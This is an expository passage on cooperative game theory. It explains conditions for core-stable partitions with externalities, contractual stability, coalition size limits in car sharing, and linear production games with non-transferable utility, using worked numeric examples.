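The top-coalition property guarantees a core-stable partition when agents agree on which coalition to form next. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) extends the idea to agents who also care how everyone else is grouped. It assumes that when a group leaves, its abandoned partners end up alone and nobody else reacts.

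The condition has two parts. First, all agents have the same set of favourite partitions, though they may rank the partitions within it differently. Second, for any two partitions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set, some coalition in $\pi$ contains only agents who prefer $\pi$ to $\pi'$ and who would be in a different coalition under $\pi'$. When both parts hold, the core is exactly this set.

For example, suppose firms 1 and 2 could merge, and so could firms 3 and 4. Either merger alone would raise everyone's profits, but if both happened, a regulator would fine all four firms. Any other merger would lose money for everyone. All four firms then have the same two favourite partitions, each with one merger, and each firm prefers the one in which it merges. If firms 1 and 2 have merged, firms 3 and 4 would like to replace that merger with their own, but they can't undo it. The same holds with the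 pairs swapped, so both partitions are stable.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Everyone would agree to move from a partition outside the set to one inside it. A group could gain by leaving $\pi$ only if it moved to another partition $\pi'$ in the set. But that move would break up a coalition whose members all prefer $\pi$, and the group can't break it up without those members, who won't take part.

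The condition becomes very demanding if agents care mainly about their own coalition and use the rest of the partition only to break ties. The set can then contain only one partition, which must be everyone's favourite. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that some sequence of moves leads to it from any starting point, whereas Fanelli and colleagues ask whether every sequence ends.

When no partition is stable, Bonifacio and colleagues look for an *absorbing set*, a smallest collection of partitions that agents never leave once they enter it. For the three researchers, this set consists of the three partitions in which two work together and the third works alone. An organiser can then predict that two researchers will be working together at any time, but not which two.

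### Consent from the agents left behind

Under individual stability, an agent can move only if the coalition it joins consents. Under *contractual individual stability*, the coalition it leaves must also consent. Every hedonic game has a partition that is stable in this second sense, because each permitted move helps the mover and harms nobody. Total utility therefore rises with each move, so the moves must end.

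If agents 1 and 2 are a pair, agent 2 would like to leave for agent 3. But agent 1's utility would fall from 10.05 to 0, so agent 1 refuses. Each of the three possible pairs is stable in this way, so whichever pair forms first stays together. Requiring a partner's consent to leave suits partners bound by a contract, but not partners who can leave freely.

*Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size* (Levinger, Hazon and colleagues, 2024) defines the *contractual strict core*, in which a group may leave only if at least one member gains and nobody inside or outside the group loses. In the games the paper studies, this core is never empty and is easy to compute.

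### Limits on coalition size

Limiting coalition size leaves fewer coalitions that can block a partition, but it doesn't guarantee that a stable partition exists. The three researchers cycle through pairs, so a limit of two wouldn't stop the cycle.

Levinger and colleagues study travellers who share cars with a limited number of seats. Any two travellers value each other equally, and no value is negative. Without the limit, everyone could travel together and no group would want to leave, so here the limit makes stability harder. When each car seats two, both travellers in a car value the pairing equally, so the greedy procedure works.

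In cars for three, a core-stable partition always exists if every friendship counts equally. To see why, first put three mutual friends in a car, since nobody can do better than two friends, and repeat until no such trio remains. Among everyone else, only two kinds of group can still block:

- two friends who both ride without a friend,
- someone riding with at most one friend, together with two other friends who both ride without one.

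Each time such a group forms, at least two people who were riding without a friend now ride with one, and at most one person loses their only friend in the group. The number of people riding with a friend therefore rises, so the process ends.

If friendships can differ in strength, the core may be empty even when cars hold only three people, and deciding whether it is empty is NP-hard. Levinger and colleagues don't know whether the core can be empty when cars are larger and friendships are equally strong. A simple method found a core-stable partition in all 100 million simulated games.

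A minimum group size can rule out even contractual individual stability. Suppose four students must form groups of two or three, and three of them are friends with each other but not with the fourth. They can only split into two pairs, so one of the friends has to work with the fourth student. That friend would leave to join the other two, and nobody would object, but the fourth student would then be alone, which violates the minimum size. If students may not leave behind a group that is too small, every pairing is stable. Bullinger and colleagues prove that, with this restriction on leaving, a Nash stable partition exists whenever any two agents value each other equally and some partition satisfies the size limits. Without equal values, only contractual individual stability is guaranteed.

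### When a coalition chooses what to produce

So far each coalition has had a fixed quality vector. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (Martínez Mori and Toriello, 2026) studies players who pool resources and choose which shared goods to produce. In its example, three bus riders each pay a dollar. A long line could serve all three, and a short line only riders 2 and 3. If the transit agency neglects the short line, riders 2 and 3 could take their two dollars and run it themselves.

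Let $\mathbf{x}$ list the amounts of the goods. A coalition $S$ with total resources $b(S)$ can choose any $\mathbf{x}$ with non-negative entries such that

$$A\mathbf{x} \leq b(S),$$

where the matrix $A$ gives the resources needed for each unit of each good. Every member receives the same $\mathbf{x}$, and player $i$ values it at $\mathbf{v}^i \cdot \mathbf{x}$, a weighted sum with the player's own weights. This resembles a multi-criteria coalition game with linear utility, but the players aren't looking for a partition. The core consists of the utilities from plans for everyone together that no group could improve on for all its members using only its own resources.

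If no player puts a negative weight on any good, the core is never empty, however much the weights differ. Suppose each of three players could get a certain level of utility in either of their two possible pairs. All three could instead work together, with each player giving half of their resources to each of their two pairs' plans, so that every plan goes ahead at half size. Each player then gets half of that utility from each of their pairs and loses nothing from the third pair's output, because no weight is negative. So everyone gets at least as much utility as before. Martínez Mori and Toriello show that a similar combination works for any number of players and any set of overlapping coalitions in which each player's shares sum to 1. By a theorem that Herbert Scarf proved in 1967, this guarantees a non-empty core.

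The three researchers show how much this assumption changes. Half of the three pairs' quality vectors, added together, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(15, 4) + (10, 10) + (9, 9)\right] = (17,\, 11.5).$$

This is worth about 14.5, 14.0 and 14.3 to the three agents, more than each could get in any pair. If they could work like this, they would all stay together. In the original game, all three together could achieve only (−1, −1).

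With negative weights, the core can be empty. Suppose three players each have one unit of money, which buys one unit of either of two goods. Players 1 and 2 have weights (2/3, 1/3), while player 3 dislikes the first good and has weights (−2/3, 1/3). Players 1 and 2 can spend their two units on the first good and get 4/3 each. To keep them from leaving, a plan for all three must give at least one of them at least 4/3, which requires at least one unit of the first good. Player 3 then gets at most 0, but could get 1/3 alone by buying the second good, so every plan gives someone a reason to leave.

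Making the weights almost parallel doesn't guarantee a stable outcome. Martínez Mori and Toriello replace the second good with many interchangeable copies, which leaves the game unchanged but adds entries on which all players agree. With 1,000 copies, the angle between the weight vectors of players 1 and 3 is only about 7 degrees. If we rescale each player's weights so that their absolute values sum to 1, no two players' weights on any good differ by more than 0.004. The theorem that Rădulescu and colleagues report for fixed quality vectors also allowed nearly equal weights, but it didn't require any of them to be negative.

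Even when the core is non-empty, a fair-looking plan can be outside it. Suppose two players have one unit of money each, and there are three goods at the same price. Player 1 values them at 1, 0 and 2/3, and player 2 at 0, 1 and 2/3. If they buy one unit of each player's favourite, both get 1. If they spend everything on the third good, both get 4/3, so the first plan is not in the core.

Even when all weights are non-negative, checking whether a plan is in the core is co-NP-complete, so no known method can quickly confirm in every large game that no group would leave. Martínez Mori and Toriello developed an algorithm that searches for the best plan in the core and applied it to Chicago's bus system. They warn that keeping every group from leaving can worsen how the benefits are shared.
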